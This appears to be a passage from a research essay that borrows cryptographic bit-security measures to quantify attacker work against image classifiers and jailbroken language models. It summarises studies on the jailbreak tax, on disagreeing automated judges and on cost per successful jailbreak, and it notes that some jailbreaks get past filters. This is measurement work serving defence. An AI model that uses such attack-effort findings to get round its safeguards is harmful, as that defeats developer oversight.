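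In the invented example, an attacker who had the universal jailbreak and could check each answer on arrival would ask each of the eight questions about twice. The attacker would need about 16 queries and one attempt at the project, compared with 256 attempts without the checks. Shannon's codebreaker gained in the same way by confirming one letter at a time instead of guessing the whole key.

A defender shouldn't count on this difficulty, because it depends on who is attacking. An expert can check the answers, and so can anyone with another good enough source. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that each new answer has an independent chance of being right, so asking again doesn't help if the model is consistently wrong about one of the eight steps.

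### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak might also make the model's answers worse. Nobody can rigorously grade bomb instructions, so Nikolić and colleagues trained or instructed models to refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions with known answers, and then jailbroke them. They also reworded school mathematics problems to be about things like bombs. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly refused these without any extra training. As a control, they reworded the same problems to be about things like unicorns.

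They recorded whether the model answered separately from whether the answer was correct. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

where the jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered.

Across eight attacks, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92 percent. The highest figures came from an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9 percent of the school problems, so a tax of 91 percent lowers its accuracy to about 8 percent. How often an attack got an answer didn't predict how good the answers were. Two attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku got an answer more than 99 percent of the time, yet accuracy fell by as much as 26 percent. The tax was no lower for larger Llama models, up to 405 billion parameters.

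The tax is a serious obstacle only to attackers who can't check the answers they get. An attacker who can recognise a correct answer has to ask 1/(1 − tax) times as often to get one, so even a tax of 92 percent adds only 3.6 bits of work. For an attacker who needs eight correct answers and can't check them, the same tax adds eight times as much, or 29 bits.

A year later the obstacle had mostly disappeared for the strongest model Anthropic researchers tested. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of biology questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 percent when it could think for as long as possible. That loss adds 0.1 bits of work for the attacker who can check answers and 0.9 bits for the one who needs eight correct answers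 and can't check them. Almost two thirds of the loss comes from one set, on multi-step DNA cloning problems, where accuracy fell from 97.0 to 73.2 percent. On the other four sets the average loss was about 3.5 percent.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. All 28 jailbreaks in the newer one are fixed templates, so it leaves out attacks that use a second model to rewrite the request, which had the highest jailbreak tax in 2025. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question, as a determined attacker would, and reported the best result. But the trend across the Claude models is hard to dismiss, because the stronger models lost no more performance than the weaker ones on nearly every jailbreak. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks put the question in some kind of code, which the weaker models often failed to decode.

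Most of these jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters. The strongest one does in 92 to 100 percent of tests on harmful biology prompts, and it reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2 percent. Some tax may remain on longer tasks. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training did biology research with tools, nine jailbreaks cut its score by 40 percent on average. This test is closer to completed harm than a multiple-choice quiz, though Zhu and colleagues warn that a better-adapted attack might lose less. They advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe. Anyone stating a work factor should probably set the tax to zero unless they have measured it for the same model, attack and task.

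### How far do automated judges disagree?

Evaluators must decide thousands of times whether a model gave a forbidden answer, so they usually leave the decision to another language model, called a judge. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge from the criterion it stands in for, which they too call an oracle. They add that a criterion can be perfectly precise and still worthless, such as one that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

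Some commonly used checks aren't much better. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026), a model asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent warned parents about the danger instead. A check that looks for standard refusal phrases scored this as a successful jailbreak. Language-model judges, all of them small models, also disagreed widely. One attack had a success rate of 6 percent with one judge and 88 percent with another. If these were chances per attempt, the attack would need about 17 attempts with the first judge and about one with the second, a difference of nearly four bits. Each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so part of the gap may come from the attack itself.

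Davis and colleagues propose a test inspired by semantic security, the requirement that a ciphertext reveal nothing useful about its message. A language model is given only the response and guesses the request it answers. The attack counts as successful if, in most comparisons, the guess matches the real request better than it matches a similar decoy. Under this test, the gap of 82 percentage points shrank to 12. However, the test misses many real successes, because about 40 percent of the responses that fully met a request didn't reveal enough of it for the model to identify it. By the paper's theorem, the true success rate could therefore be up to 1.7 times the measured one.

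Comparisons with human labels give mixed results. In *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, the best judge came within 0.34 percentage points of the success rate that people had assigned, while LlamaGuard and JailJudge were off by about 8 points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges, including versions of both, and found them little better than chance. It used 6,642 human labels, but only for responses that a separate judge had already flagged as harmful. That selection leaves out the easy refusals, which probably explains much of the difference. The labels also recorded whether the model complied, and instructions that would never work could still count as harmful, so even the human standard in that study measures the lowest goal, a forbidden answer of any quality.

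Rankings depend less on the choice of judge than absolute figures do. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), two judges gave different success rates for 79 models but ranked them in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.87. That agreement may be enough for choosing the safer of two models, but a work factor is an absolute figure, so it still depends on the judge.

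A judge's false alarms also limit how large a work factor anyone can measure. Suppose a judge mistakes one refusal in a thousand for a forbidden answer. The first false alarm then comes after about a thousand attempts on average, so automatic measurement can't reach work factors much above 10 bits unless people check the apparent successes by hand. One of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. At that error rate, a model that refused all 10,000 would appear to fail about ten times. In one of the paper's comparisons, this attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

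## How are attacker work and success probability combined?

Even after we define what counts as a break, an attacker can do less work in exchange for a lower chance of success. Someone who wants a 128-bit key can try all 2¹²⁸ keys and be certain of finding it, or try a single key and succeed with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Cryptographers put such attacks on one scale by dividing the work by the chance of success. An attack with work T and success probability ε scores log₂(T/ε) bits, and the security level of a scheme is the lowest score of any attack on it. This makes sense if an attacker can recognise a success and, after a failure, try again with the same chance as before. Some important games in cryptography don't meet these conditions, and attacks on classifiers often don't either.

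### Repeating an attack until it works

Take an attack that costs 2⁸⁰ operations and succeeds with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. If the attacker runs it N times and the runs are independent, at least one of them succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

which is close to Nε as long as Nε is small. With N = 1/ε, or 2⁴⁰ runs, the probability is about 63 percent. The total work is 2⁸⁰ × 2⁴⁰ = 2¹²⁰ operations, so the attack scores 120 bits. An attacker who wants to be 99 percent sure needs 4.6 times as many runs, which adds 2.2 bits. Cryptographers usually ignore constants of that size.

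In key search, the ratio of work to success probability is the same wherever the attacker stops. Trying 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹²⁸ keys succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁸, so the ratio is again 2¹²⁸. A 128-bit level therefore limits the success probability for any amount of work. For example, an attacker who can perform only 2⁶⁰ operations has at most a 2⁻⁶⁸ chance of success.

Cryptographers call this kind of problem a search game. The attacker looks for one right answer among a huge number of wrong ones, and can usually check whether an answer is right, as with a forged signature. *Bit Security as Computational Cost for Winning Games with High Probability* (Watanabe and Yasunaga, 2021) defines repetition for these games. The attacker gets a freshly generated challenge in each run and wins by solving any one of them. Strictly, then, T/ε is the work needed to break some instance, not the one the attacker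 cares about most. With random keys the difference is small, because a good cipher has few if any easy keys.

### When the answer is yes or no

In a decision game, the attacker has to tell two cases apart, such as which of two messages a ciphertext encrypts. Guessing is right half the time, so cryptographers replace ε with the advantage δ, which is twice the success probability minus one. But the attacker can't tell which guesses are correct, so they can only repeat the attack and take the majority answer.

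Suppose an attack gives the right answer 51 percent of the time, so δ = 0.02. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs reaches 99 percent accuracy after about 13,500 runs, roughly five times 1/δ². After 50 runs, the number implied by T/δ, the vote is right only about 56 percent of the time. The useful signal grows in proportion to the number of runs and the noise grows with its square root, so halving the advantage quadruples the work. This is why T/δ² is used in decision games. According to Lee, in *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage* (2024), cryptographers often used it without a satisfactory account of why the two kinds of game should differ.

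The anomaly that pushed them towards the square concerns pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that should look random. A linear test adds up a fixed selection of the output bits and checks whether the sum is odd or even. For any generator with a 128-bit seed, some selection gives an advantage of about 2⁻⁶⁴ or more, and the test takes almost no work. By T/δ, no such generator could have much more than 64 bits of security, however well somebody designed it, although finding the seed by search takes about 2¹²⁸ trials. (Nobody need know which selection works. Like the program that simply prints an adversarial example, the test counts because it exists.)

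Squaring the advantage brings the linear test back to 128 bits, but it gives a much simpler attack the wrong score. In that attack, the attacker guesses one seed, runs the generator on it, and answers "generator" if the output matches and "random" otherwise. The comparison of the two attacks below ignores constants and counts each attempt as one operation.

| Attack on a 128-bit seed | Advantage δ | log₂(T/δ) | log₂(T/δ²) | Work to be nearly certain |
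|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear test | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 64 bits | 128 bits | 128 bits |
| Guessing one seed | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 128 bits | 256 bits | 128 bits |

A match is practically conclusive, so an attacker who guesses seeds needs no majority vote over repeated runs, and the inverse square of the advantage overstates the work required. Judged by advantage alone, the linear test looks 2⁶⁴ times better than guessing seeds, but the two attacks need the same work to give a reliable answer. Watanabe and Yasunaga use a similar pair of attacks in *Unified View for Notions of Bit Security* to ask whether the linear test is really that much more sophisticated.

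### Letting the attacker say "don't know"

The seed guesser's trouble is that it has to answer even when it has learned nothing. Micciancio and Walter (2018), in *On the bit security of cryptographic primitives*, let the attacker declare failure instead. Let r be the probability that the attacker gives an answer at all, and c the probability that an answer, once given, is correct. The score in a decision game becomes

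log₂( T / (r(2c − 1)²) )

For a search game it is still log₂(T/ε), with ε = rc.

An attacker might know the right answer 1 percent of the time and have no idea otherwise. If it answers only when it knows, then r = 0.01 and c = 1, and the denominator is 0.01. If it flips a coin the rest of the time, then r = 1 and c = 0.505, and the denominator is 0.0001. The attacker knows the same amount in both cases, but the coin flips hide which answers are informed, and this makes the denominator 100 times smaller, a difference of 6.6 bits. The linear test always answers, so its figure stays at 128 bits. The seed guesser answers only when it finds a match, and its figure is about 129 bits.

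This was useful in practice because many schemes, especially lattice-based ones, draw random numbers from distributions that a computer can only approximate. Under the old way of measuring security, ordinary floating-point arithmetic, with its 53 bits of precision, seemed to limit a scheme's guarantee to about 53 bits. Micciancio and Walter showed that the same arithmetic can support 100-bit security in decision games too. Earlier results of this kind had covered only search games and special decision games.

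Their general definition, which comes from information theory, measures the fraction of the uncertainty about the secret that the attacker's output removes. A slightly biased answer removes an amount proportional to the square of its bias. Watanabe and Yasunaga objected that the resulting number had no clear meaning of its own. They argued that giving the values people expected isn't enough to justify a definition, because nobody can check a security level by experiment.

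### Two definitions based on repetition

Their own definition again relies on repeating the attack. An inner adversary plays the game once, at cost T. An outer adversary runs the inner one N times and uses the results. The bit security is the smallest log₂(NT) over all such pairs that win with probability 0.99 (or another value fixed in advance). If a scheme has 128 bits of security, an attacker has to spend about 2¹²⁸ operations to be nearly sure of winning.

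In a search game the outer adversary needs one success among N fresh challenges, which gives T/ε again. In a decision game the secret bit stays the same throughout, and the outer adversary has to infer it from N answers. How many answers that takes depends on how differently the inner adversary behaves in the two cases. Watanabe and Yasunaga measure this with the Rényi divergence of order 1/2,

D = −2 ln Σ √(P(x)Q(x))

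where P and Q are the probabilities of each answer x in the two cases. N is then about 1/D. For the linear test D is about δ², and for the seed guesser it is about δ, so one formula gives 128 bits for both. The definition assumes that the N answers are independent and come from the same distribution, and that N runs cost N times as much as one.

Lee's definition treats search and decision games the same way. An observer watches an attacker play repeatedly, seeing only wins and losses, and has to tell whether it is the real attacker or a dummy, whose moves don't depend on anything it receives. The bit security is the total work the attacker has to do before the observer can tell. This takes about 1/H² games, where H is the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The results for the two kinds of game differ only because of how often the dummy wins. In a search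 game it almost never wins, so H² is about ε/2 and the total work is proportional to T/ε. In a decision game it wins half the time, so H² is proportional to the square of the advantage.

Lee also found awkward cases in the earlier definitions. Under Watanabe and Yasunaga's definition, every search game has a finite level, because an attacker who guesses at random eventually wins. This holds even for message tags that no attacker can forge better than by guessing, whatever their computing power. In Lee's version, the dummy wins as often as any real attacker against such a scheme, so the scheme gets an infinite level. Neither earlier definition covers the standard forgery game for signatures, and essentially the same game can get two different levels depending on how it is written.

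For decision games, though, the first two definitions agree up to a constant number of bits. Watanabe and Yasunaga argued this in their second paper, after also allowing their inner adversary to answer "don't know". Micciancio and Schultz-Wu (2024), in *Bit Security*, found and closed a gap in the step that returns to adversaries who must answer, and gave a simpler proof. The agreement holds only for the best attack on a scheme. A badly labelled attack, such as one that outputs "don't know" exactly when it has learned the secret, can have zero advantage under the 2018 formula, while the Rényi measure still detects it.

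Micciancio and Schultz-Wu also described the best attacker under the 2018 formula when the probabilities are known. It needs no randomness and answers only when the odds favoring one case reach a threshold, which is never higher than three to one.

### The formula applied to a classifier

Finding an adversarial example within a distance limit is a search game, since the attacker can run the classifier and check. So T/ε is the natural formula. An attack that takes 100 gradient steps per picture and succeeds on 30 percent of pictures scores

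log₂(100 / 0.3) ≈ 8.4 bits

in units of gradient steps, each of which is itself a large number of arithmetic operations. Suppose a new defence cuts the success rate to 1 percent. Most researchers would call that a breakthrough. The score rises to 13.3 bits, a gain of 4.9, which is what the defender would get from an attack that still worked on 30 percent of pictures but took 30 times as many steps.

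The size of the test set also limits how high a measured score can go. With 10,000 pictures, the smallest measurable success rate above zero is one in 10,000, so the highest measurable score for a 100-step attack is about 20 bits. A score of 128 bits with the same attack would require a success rate of about 2⁻¹²¹, which is too small to measure with any test set.

The formula also counts ordinary errors as successful attacks. Suppose a spam filter misses 5 percent of unaltered spam and an attack raises this to 8 percent. The filter's owner cares about the full 8 percent, but most of those successes would have happened without the attack. Lee's dummy is a way to separate them from the rest. By the bounds in Lee's paper, an observer would need between 600 and 2,100 attempts to be 99 percent sure that the attack has any effect.

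### When some pictures always fall

The formula's bigger problem is that it assumes retries are independent. Suppose the 100-step attack always works on 1 percent of the pictures and never works on the rest. The formula gives 10,000 steps, or 13.3 bits, but that figure is wrong for every picture. An easy picture takes 100 steps, or 6.6 bits, and a hard one can't be broken by this attack with any number of steps.

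The figure describes one kind of attacker, who is content to fool the classifier on any picture and keeps drawing new ones at random, as in a search game with a fresh challenge each time. An attacker who can recognise the easy pictures in advance needs 100 steps, and one who must use a particular hard picture fails.

Three hypothetical classifiers show how much information the single number omits. One run of the attack succeeds on 1 percent of pictures for each classifier, so each scores 13.3 bits. The table shows the share of pictures on which the attack has succeeded at least once after repeated runs on every picture.

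| Chance per run | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every picture | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% for a tenth of pictures, 0 for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% for one picture in a hundred, 0 for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In cryptography, statistical security limits an attacker's success probability even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu note that designers often accept 80 bits of statistical security where they would want 128 bits of computational security, and that some protocols have a figure for each. The third classifier in the table resembles a statistically secure scheme, but with only 6.6 bits.

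Real language models seem to lie between these extremes. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated attempts at 159 harmful requests on several models. For any single request, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k, as independence predicts. Averaged over the requests, it shrinks much more slowly, roughly as k⁻ᵇ for some constant b. Let p be a request's chance of success per attempt. They proved that, under mild conditions, the slower decline happens exactly when enough requests have a tiny p, with the density of p proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. Llama 3 8B was the exception, because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, which left no hard requests to slow the average decline.

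If b is 1/2, each halving of the share of requests that have not yet succeeded takes four times as many attempts, or two more bits. If b is 1 or less, the average number of attempts per request is infinite because the hardest requests dominate the average. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the power law is only approximate, because requests with an extremely small chance of success are too rare to sustain it, so b slowly rises as the number of attempts grows.

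Evans's 2018 figures for the work needed to attack an image classifier on each image are old but still useful for seeing how much that work varies between images. He gave the comparison for CIFAR-10, discussed earlier, and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Attack | Average cost | Average for the 20 easiest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, CIFAR-10 | 82 iterations | 3.6 iterations | 4.5 bits |
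| White-box, MNIST | 566 iterations | 174 iterations | 1.7 bits |
| Black-box, CIFAR-10 | 60,378 queries | 15,795 queries | 1.9 bits |
| Black-box, MNIST | 117,820 queries | 50,240 queries | 1.2 bits |

The difference is between one and five bits, depending on both the attack and the data, so a standard correction wouldn't work. The pictures that are hardest to attack are a bigger problem. The black-box attack gave up after 256,000 queries, and some pictures had still not been misclassified. Nobody knows how many queries they would have needed, so an average has to either leave them out or count them as needing 256,000.

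### Partial guessing

Password researchers had the same problem and have a reasonable fix. In *The science of guessing* (2012), Bonneau analysed nearly 70 million Yahoo passwords using only counts of how often each one occurred. The traditional measure, guesswork, is the average number of guesses needed to find a user's password when the attacker tries the most common ones first. Bonneau used a leak of 32 million passwords from the gaming site RockYou to show how absurd this average can be. More than twenty users, about one in two million, seemed to have random 128-bit strings as passwords. They alone push the site's average above 2¹⁰⁶ guesses, although most of the other users had ordinary weak passwords.

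Real attackers give up on the hard accounts, so Bonneau measured partial success instead, in three ways:

- The β-success-rate is the share of accounts that fall if the attacker makes at most β guesses on each.
- The α-work-factor is the smallest number of guesses per account that breaks a share α of them.
- The α-guesswork is the average number of guesses per account on the way to that share. It is lower because the attacker stops working on an account once it falls.

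One converts a work factor to bits by dividing it by the share of passwords broken and taking the base-2 logarithm. If all N passwords were equally common, breaking a share α would take αN guesses, and dividing by α would give N. This ratio is T/ε again, but with a separate value for each α. Bonneau estimated that passwords provide under 10 bits of security against an attacker who tries a few common guesses on many accounts online, and about 20 bits against one who has stolen the password file and can try a large dictionary.

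The same method works for pictures. Suppose an attack on a classifier succeeds for 1 percent of pictures within 10 steps, 10 percent within 100 and half within 10,000, but still fails for a fifth of them after a million.

| Share α | Steps per picture | Work factor | Divided by α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3.3 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 10% | 100 | 6.6 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 50% | 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 14.3 bits |
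| 90% | over 1,000,000 | over 19.9 bits | over 20.1 bits |

An evaluator who runs the attack for 10,000 steps reports a 50 percent success rate and, by T/ε, 14.3 bits. One who stops at 100 steps reports 10 percent and 10 bits. The longer evaluation therefore makes the classifier look weaker by its success rate but stronger by its score in bits. The lower score is the right one for an attacker who will take any picture, because the security level is a minimum over all attacks, including shortened versions of the same one. The stopping point made no difference with key search, but here an evaluator has to try several stopping points.

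When password frequencies are known, the best attack is obvious, so Bonneau could calculate the work it takes without running any cracking software. This avoids a problem with real cracking tools, whose results depend heavily on who runs them. Two teams attacked the same set of passwords three years apart, and the second was about a hundred times more efficient (a difference of 6.6 bits) because it had a better word list. Nobody knows the best attack on a neural network, however, so any table like the one above is based on the attacks somebody happened to run.

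### Cost per success in 2026

Some recent work on jailbreaks uses T/ε without the logarithm. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) defines the cost per successful jailbreak as the attacker's average effort per request divided by the success rate. Effort is measured in conversation turns, attempts or search iterations, depending on the attack, so the values for different attacks aren't comparable. The paper therefore reports the value for a defended model divided by the value for the same model without the defence. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the number of bits the defence adds.

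For their own defence on Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio ranged from 3.1 to 121.9 across seven attacks, or from 1.6 to 6.9 bits. The highest ratio combines a 51-fold drop in the attack's success rate, from 86.7 to 1.7 percent, with longer runs. It looks less reliable given that 1.7 percent of 120 requests is only two successful requests. If the defence had blocked one of them, the ratio would have roughly doubled.

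Miah and colleagues mention Bonneau's work as a parallel. Their ratio avoids the infinite averages because a failed attack adds only the effort spent on it. But it still pools easy and hard requests, so it measures the effort of a jailbreak for an attacker who would accept any of the 120 answers.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, discount the success rate instead of dividing work by it. A success on the first call to the model counts as 1. A later success loses 0.2 × (K/N)², where K is the number of extra calls and N is the maximum allowed. They reason that every call gives the model's operator another chance to notice the attack.

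A success on the last permitted call still counts as 0.8, so the discount is at most 20 percent. Against the model Vicuna 7B, an attack with a budget of 250 steps succeeded on 54 percent of requests, and a single-call attack succeeded on about 16 percent. The longer attack is still far ahead after the discount, at 45 percent. Dividing the full budget by the success rate puts the single-call attack ahead, with about six calls per success against about 460 steps for the longer attack, a difference of about six bits. For a third attack, the discounted score is exactly 80 percent of the success rate on all three models in the study, as if each success had used the entire budget, so the score adds no information to the success rate. The discount also depends on N, so allowing more calls raises the score of an attack that succeeds on its tenth call.

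For an attacker who pays for each call, cost per success is the more useful of the two, and it converts easily into money. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does this by multiplying the price of an attempt by the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) argues against using a single figure and proposes reporting compliance, harm and cost separately, along with a curve of how many requests have succeeded after each number of attempts. The curve gives Bonneau's work factor for every share of requests, and also the T/ε score, which is taken at the budget that makes it lowest. It is also close to the advantage function that Bellare and colleagues proposed for encryption. A measured curve covers only the attacks that somebody tried, rather than every possible attack as their function does, so the true curve is at least as high.

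## Does a perturbation budget measure attacker work?

Any curve of successes against attempts depends on what the attacker may submit. For pictures, the usual limit is a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to the original. Researchers nearly always state the budget when they attack an image classifier but often leave out the work, so readers can mistake one for the other. The budget limits which altered pictures count, while the work factor is the amount of work needed to find one that fools the classifier.

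### How many pictures does a budget allow?

Moving each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values by at most one level already allows about 2⁴⁸⁶⁹ altered pictures, as noted earlier. A more common budget is 8 levels up or down on a scale from 0 to 255, which researchers write as 8/255. That leaves 17 choices for each value, so the attacker can choose among up to

17³⁰⁷² ≈ 2¹²⁵⁵⁷

pictures. A cipher with that many keys would have a security level of 12,557 bits if nobody knew a better attack than trying them all.

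An attacker who has the weights can skip almost all of that search. The standard gradient attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the whole picture slightly at each step to increase the classifier's error while staying within the budget. One undefended network tested in *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a way to harden networks, classified 94.5 percent of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Under PGD with 40 steps from each of five starting points, it got none right. The attack took at most 200 steps per picture, or 7.6 bits.

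In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the attack step at which each picture first failed, using a small network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. On the undefended network, most pictures failed after a single step.

The number of permitted pictures is also misleading because it can grow without making an attack harder. Adding a bit to a key doubles the number of possible keys but leaves only one correct key, so the search gets harder. A larger budget permits more pictures that fool the classifier and removes none, so the least work needed for a successful attack can only stay the same or fall. Raising the budget from 1 level to 8 multiplies the number of permitted pictures by about 2⁷⁶⁸⁸ but can't raise the work factor.

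Durgule also varied the budget while keeping the attack at 20 steps from each of three starting points. A network trained to resist changes of up to a tenth of the full brightness range classified 73 percent of pictures correctly at that budget and 8 percent at twice that budget.

### Pictures with no adversarial example

Exhaustive search always finds a cipher's key in the end, but an attacker who has to stay within a budget may be looking for something that doesn't exist. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write δ*(x) for the smallest change that makes the classifier get picture x wrong. For a budget ε, there are two cases:

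- If δ*(x) is larger than ε, no permitted picture fools the classifier and the work factor is infinite.
- If δ*(x) is no larger than ε, the work factor is finite, but it could be anything from a single step to 2¹²⁵⁵⁷ trials.

Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier still gets right under attack. Its true value is the share of pictures whose work factor is infinite. A measured value can only equal or exceed the true value, because an attack may miss adversarial examples.

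Robust accuracy levels off as attackers do more work, whereas in key search, tripling the work triples the chance of success. A hardened network in *MemLoss* correctly classified 52.23 percent of CIFAR-10 test images after 40 steps of PGD, 52.13 percent after 200, and 52.10 percent after both 500 and 1,000. Going from 40 steps to 1,000 therefore caused only 13 more errors on 10,000 images. Scionis and colleagues combined attacks and measured work in queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the network. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the two most robust CIFAR-10 networks kept 67.8 and 67.9 percent accuracy after 4,000 queries per image, and the same after 8,000 and 12,000.

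Many of the surviving pictures probably have no adversarial example within the budget, but a plateau doesn't prove it. *MemLoss* reports that restarting the 40-step attack from 20 points, for a total of 800 steps, lowered accuracy to 51.82 percent, further than the single run of 1,000 steps did. It also reports a hardened network with an accuracy of 53.0 percent under PGD with five starting points but 49.8 percent under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. So roughly 320 pictures that had survived PGD did have adversarial examples. Only a certificate, a proof that no permitted change works, can show that a picture's work factor is infinite.

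The plateau doesn't slow an attacker who doesn't need to fool the network on a particular picture. Such an attacker can expect to succeed against one of the two best networks within about 12,500 queries (4,000 divided by 0.32), or 13.6 bits, counting the network's ordinary errors as successes.

### Small and large budgets, low and high work

McDonald and colleagues, whose study of reasoning and robustness was discussed earlier, also measured work at two budgets. They attacked three models that answer questions about pictures, and counted the PGD steps needed to make a model give the attacker's chosen wrong answer. Each number below is an average over 12 attacks on four pictures, with a limit of 100 steps.

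| Budget | Low work | High work |
|---|---|---|
| Small (16/255) | Undefended model: 5.7 steps | Strongly hardened model: no success in 100 steps |
| Large (64/255) | Lightly hardened model: 6.7 steps | Strongly hardened model: 25.4 steps |

The larger budget made no clear difference to the undefended model, which took 6.2 steps to break, but it cut the work for the lightly hardened model from 18.8 steps to 6.7. Work can also change while the budget stays the same. Adding a defensive instruction to the prompt, repeated five times, raised the work needed to break the strongly hardened model from 25.4 steps to 63.2. That is a gain of 1.3 bits, but the total is still only 6 bits.

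*RobustBlack* (2024) found a larger contrast using two black-box attacks with a budget of only 4/255. They fooled an undefended network 81 and 90 percent of the time. Against a hardened version, the attacks succeeded 2.6 and 5.2 percent of the time, even with four times the computation. Dividing work by success rate gives an increase in attacker work of six to seven bits, but if most of the remaining pictures have no adversarial example within this budget, further work won't help on those pictures.

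Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its perturbation budget, despite many attempts. They ignored the budget and drew a line across each digit at a random angle. The digits were still readable, and the attack took a median of six queries to cause an error, with no access to the weights.

### Obfuscated gradients

An attack on a picture can also fail because the defence has made the gradient useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how some defences add a step, such as heavy compression, after which the gradient no longer points towards adversarial examples. The examples still exist, and an attack that works around the added step finds them. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that this paper and two related ones had shown to be weaker than their designers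 reported.

These defences increased the work needed for only one kind of attack. A security level depends on the attack that takes the least work, so it doesn't change if a defence makes one attack take a thousand times more work but doesn't affect an easy alternative.

It is still easy to mistake a poorly configured attack for a robust defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined a defence that repeatedly compresses each picture as a JPEG before classifying it. With ten rounds of compression, accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 was 58.9 percent when the attack modelled all ten rounds and 7.0 percent when it modelled only one. Increasing the compression to 50 rounds changed both figures by less than 0.2 percentage points. The apparent robustness came almost entirely from how many rounds the attack modelled, and the more successful attack should also need less computation.

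Obfuscation doesn't have to be deliberate. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) followed ordinary networks, not trained to resist attacks, through a million training steps on CIFAR-10. Late in training, some suddenly seemed to become robust to PGD, but better-scaled versions of the attack reduced their accuracy to almost zero.

Gilmer and colleagues recommend checking for hardness inversion, where a defence appears more robust against a more powerful attacker. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so higher measured robustness against the white-box attacker means that the white-box attack was poor. This check doesn't catch every case. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports that a face classifier with a privacy defence, tested at a budget of 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255), kept 88.8 percent accuracy under a query-only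 attack and 0.9 percent under a gradient attack. These results show no inversion, but an evaluator who had run only the query-only attack would have reported a robust network.

### Do real attackers keep their changes small?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make a change that nobody could notice, and found no convincing example. Researchers often cite a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning, and always works.

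An attacker who can keep submitting pictures doesn't need to alter them and can just wait for the classifier to make a mistake. Hardening often shortens that wait. In *MemLoss*, hardening lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 94.5 to 83.1 percent, so the average number of pictures an attacker has to submit before an error fell from about 18 to 6, a loss of 1.6 bits of security.

The argument for small budgets is that a program can grade the test without asking a person what each picture shows. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped introduce the rule as an easily evaluated toy problem, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder ones. He still thinks such work can be useful basic research. But the paper reports that the best defences are mostly optimised for the exact rule in the test and seem not to help under other rules.

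Scionis and colleagues' newer figures support this. The two networks that kept about 68 percent accuracy when each value could change by up to 8/255 kept only 10.4 and 9.5 percent when the budget limited the total change across all values. The second budget allowed about an eighth as much total change (3,060 levels instead of 24,576), but the attacker could concentrate it on a few values. Changing the size of the budget also changes rankings. Under L2 distance, it moved 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places.

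*Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) proves that this dependence can be unavoidable. In a simplified version of the paper's artificial example, each input contains three copies of its label, each encrypted under a different very large key, and the classifier has room to store only one key. The attacker may alter one of the three encrypted labels. If the designer knows in advance which one, the classifier can store the key for another and is never fooled. If the rule is chosen after the classifier is built, it can allow the attacker to alter the label that the classifier reads. The attacker's work factor then falls from infinite to almost nothing, though the classifier is the same. The full proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and doesn't show that real image classifiers have this problem.

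A small perturbation budget is therefore a reasonable way to compare defences under the same limit. A work factor measured within that budget applies only to attackers who stay within it, so anyone reporting the work factor in bits must also state the budget and the metric.

### A budget for text

Language models have no natural perturbation budget. An attacker usually writes the whole prompt, so there is no original to stay close to, and adding a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. With so few limits on the prompt, one that works very likely exists, so the important quantity is the work needed to find it. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore limits the number of queries an attacker can make and counts the attacker's computation, but does not limit how far a prompt may change.

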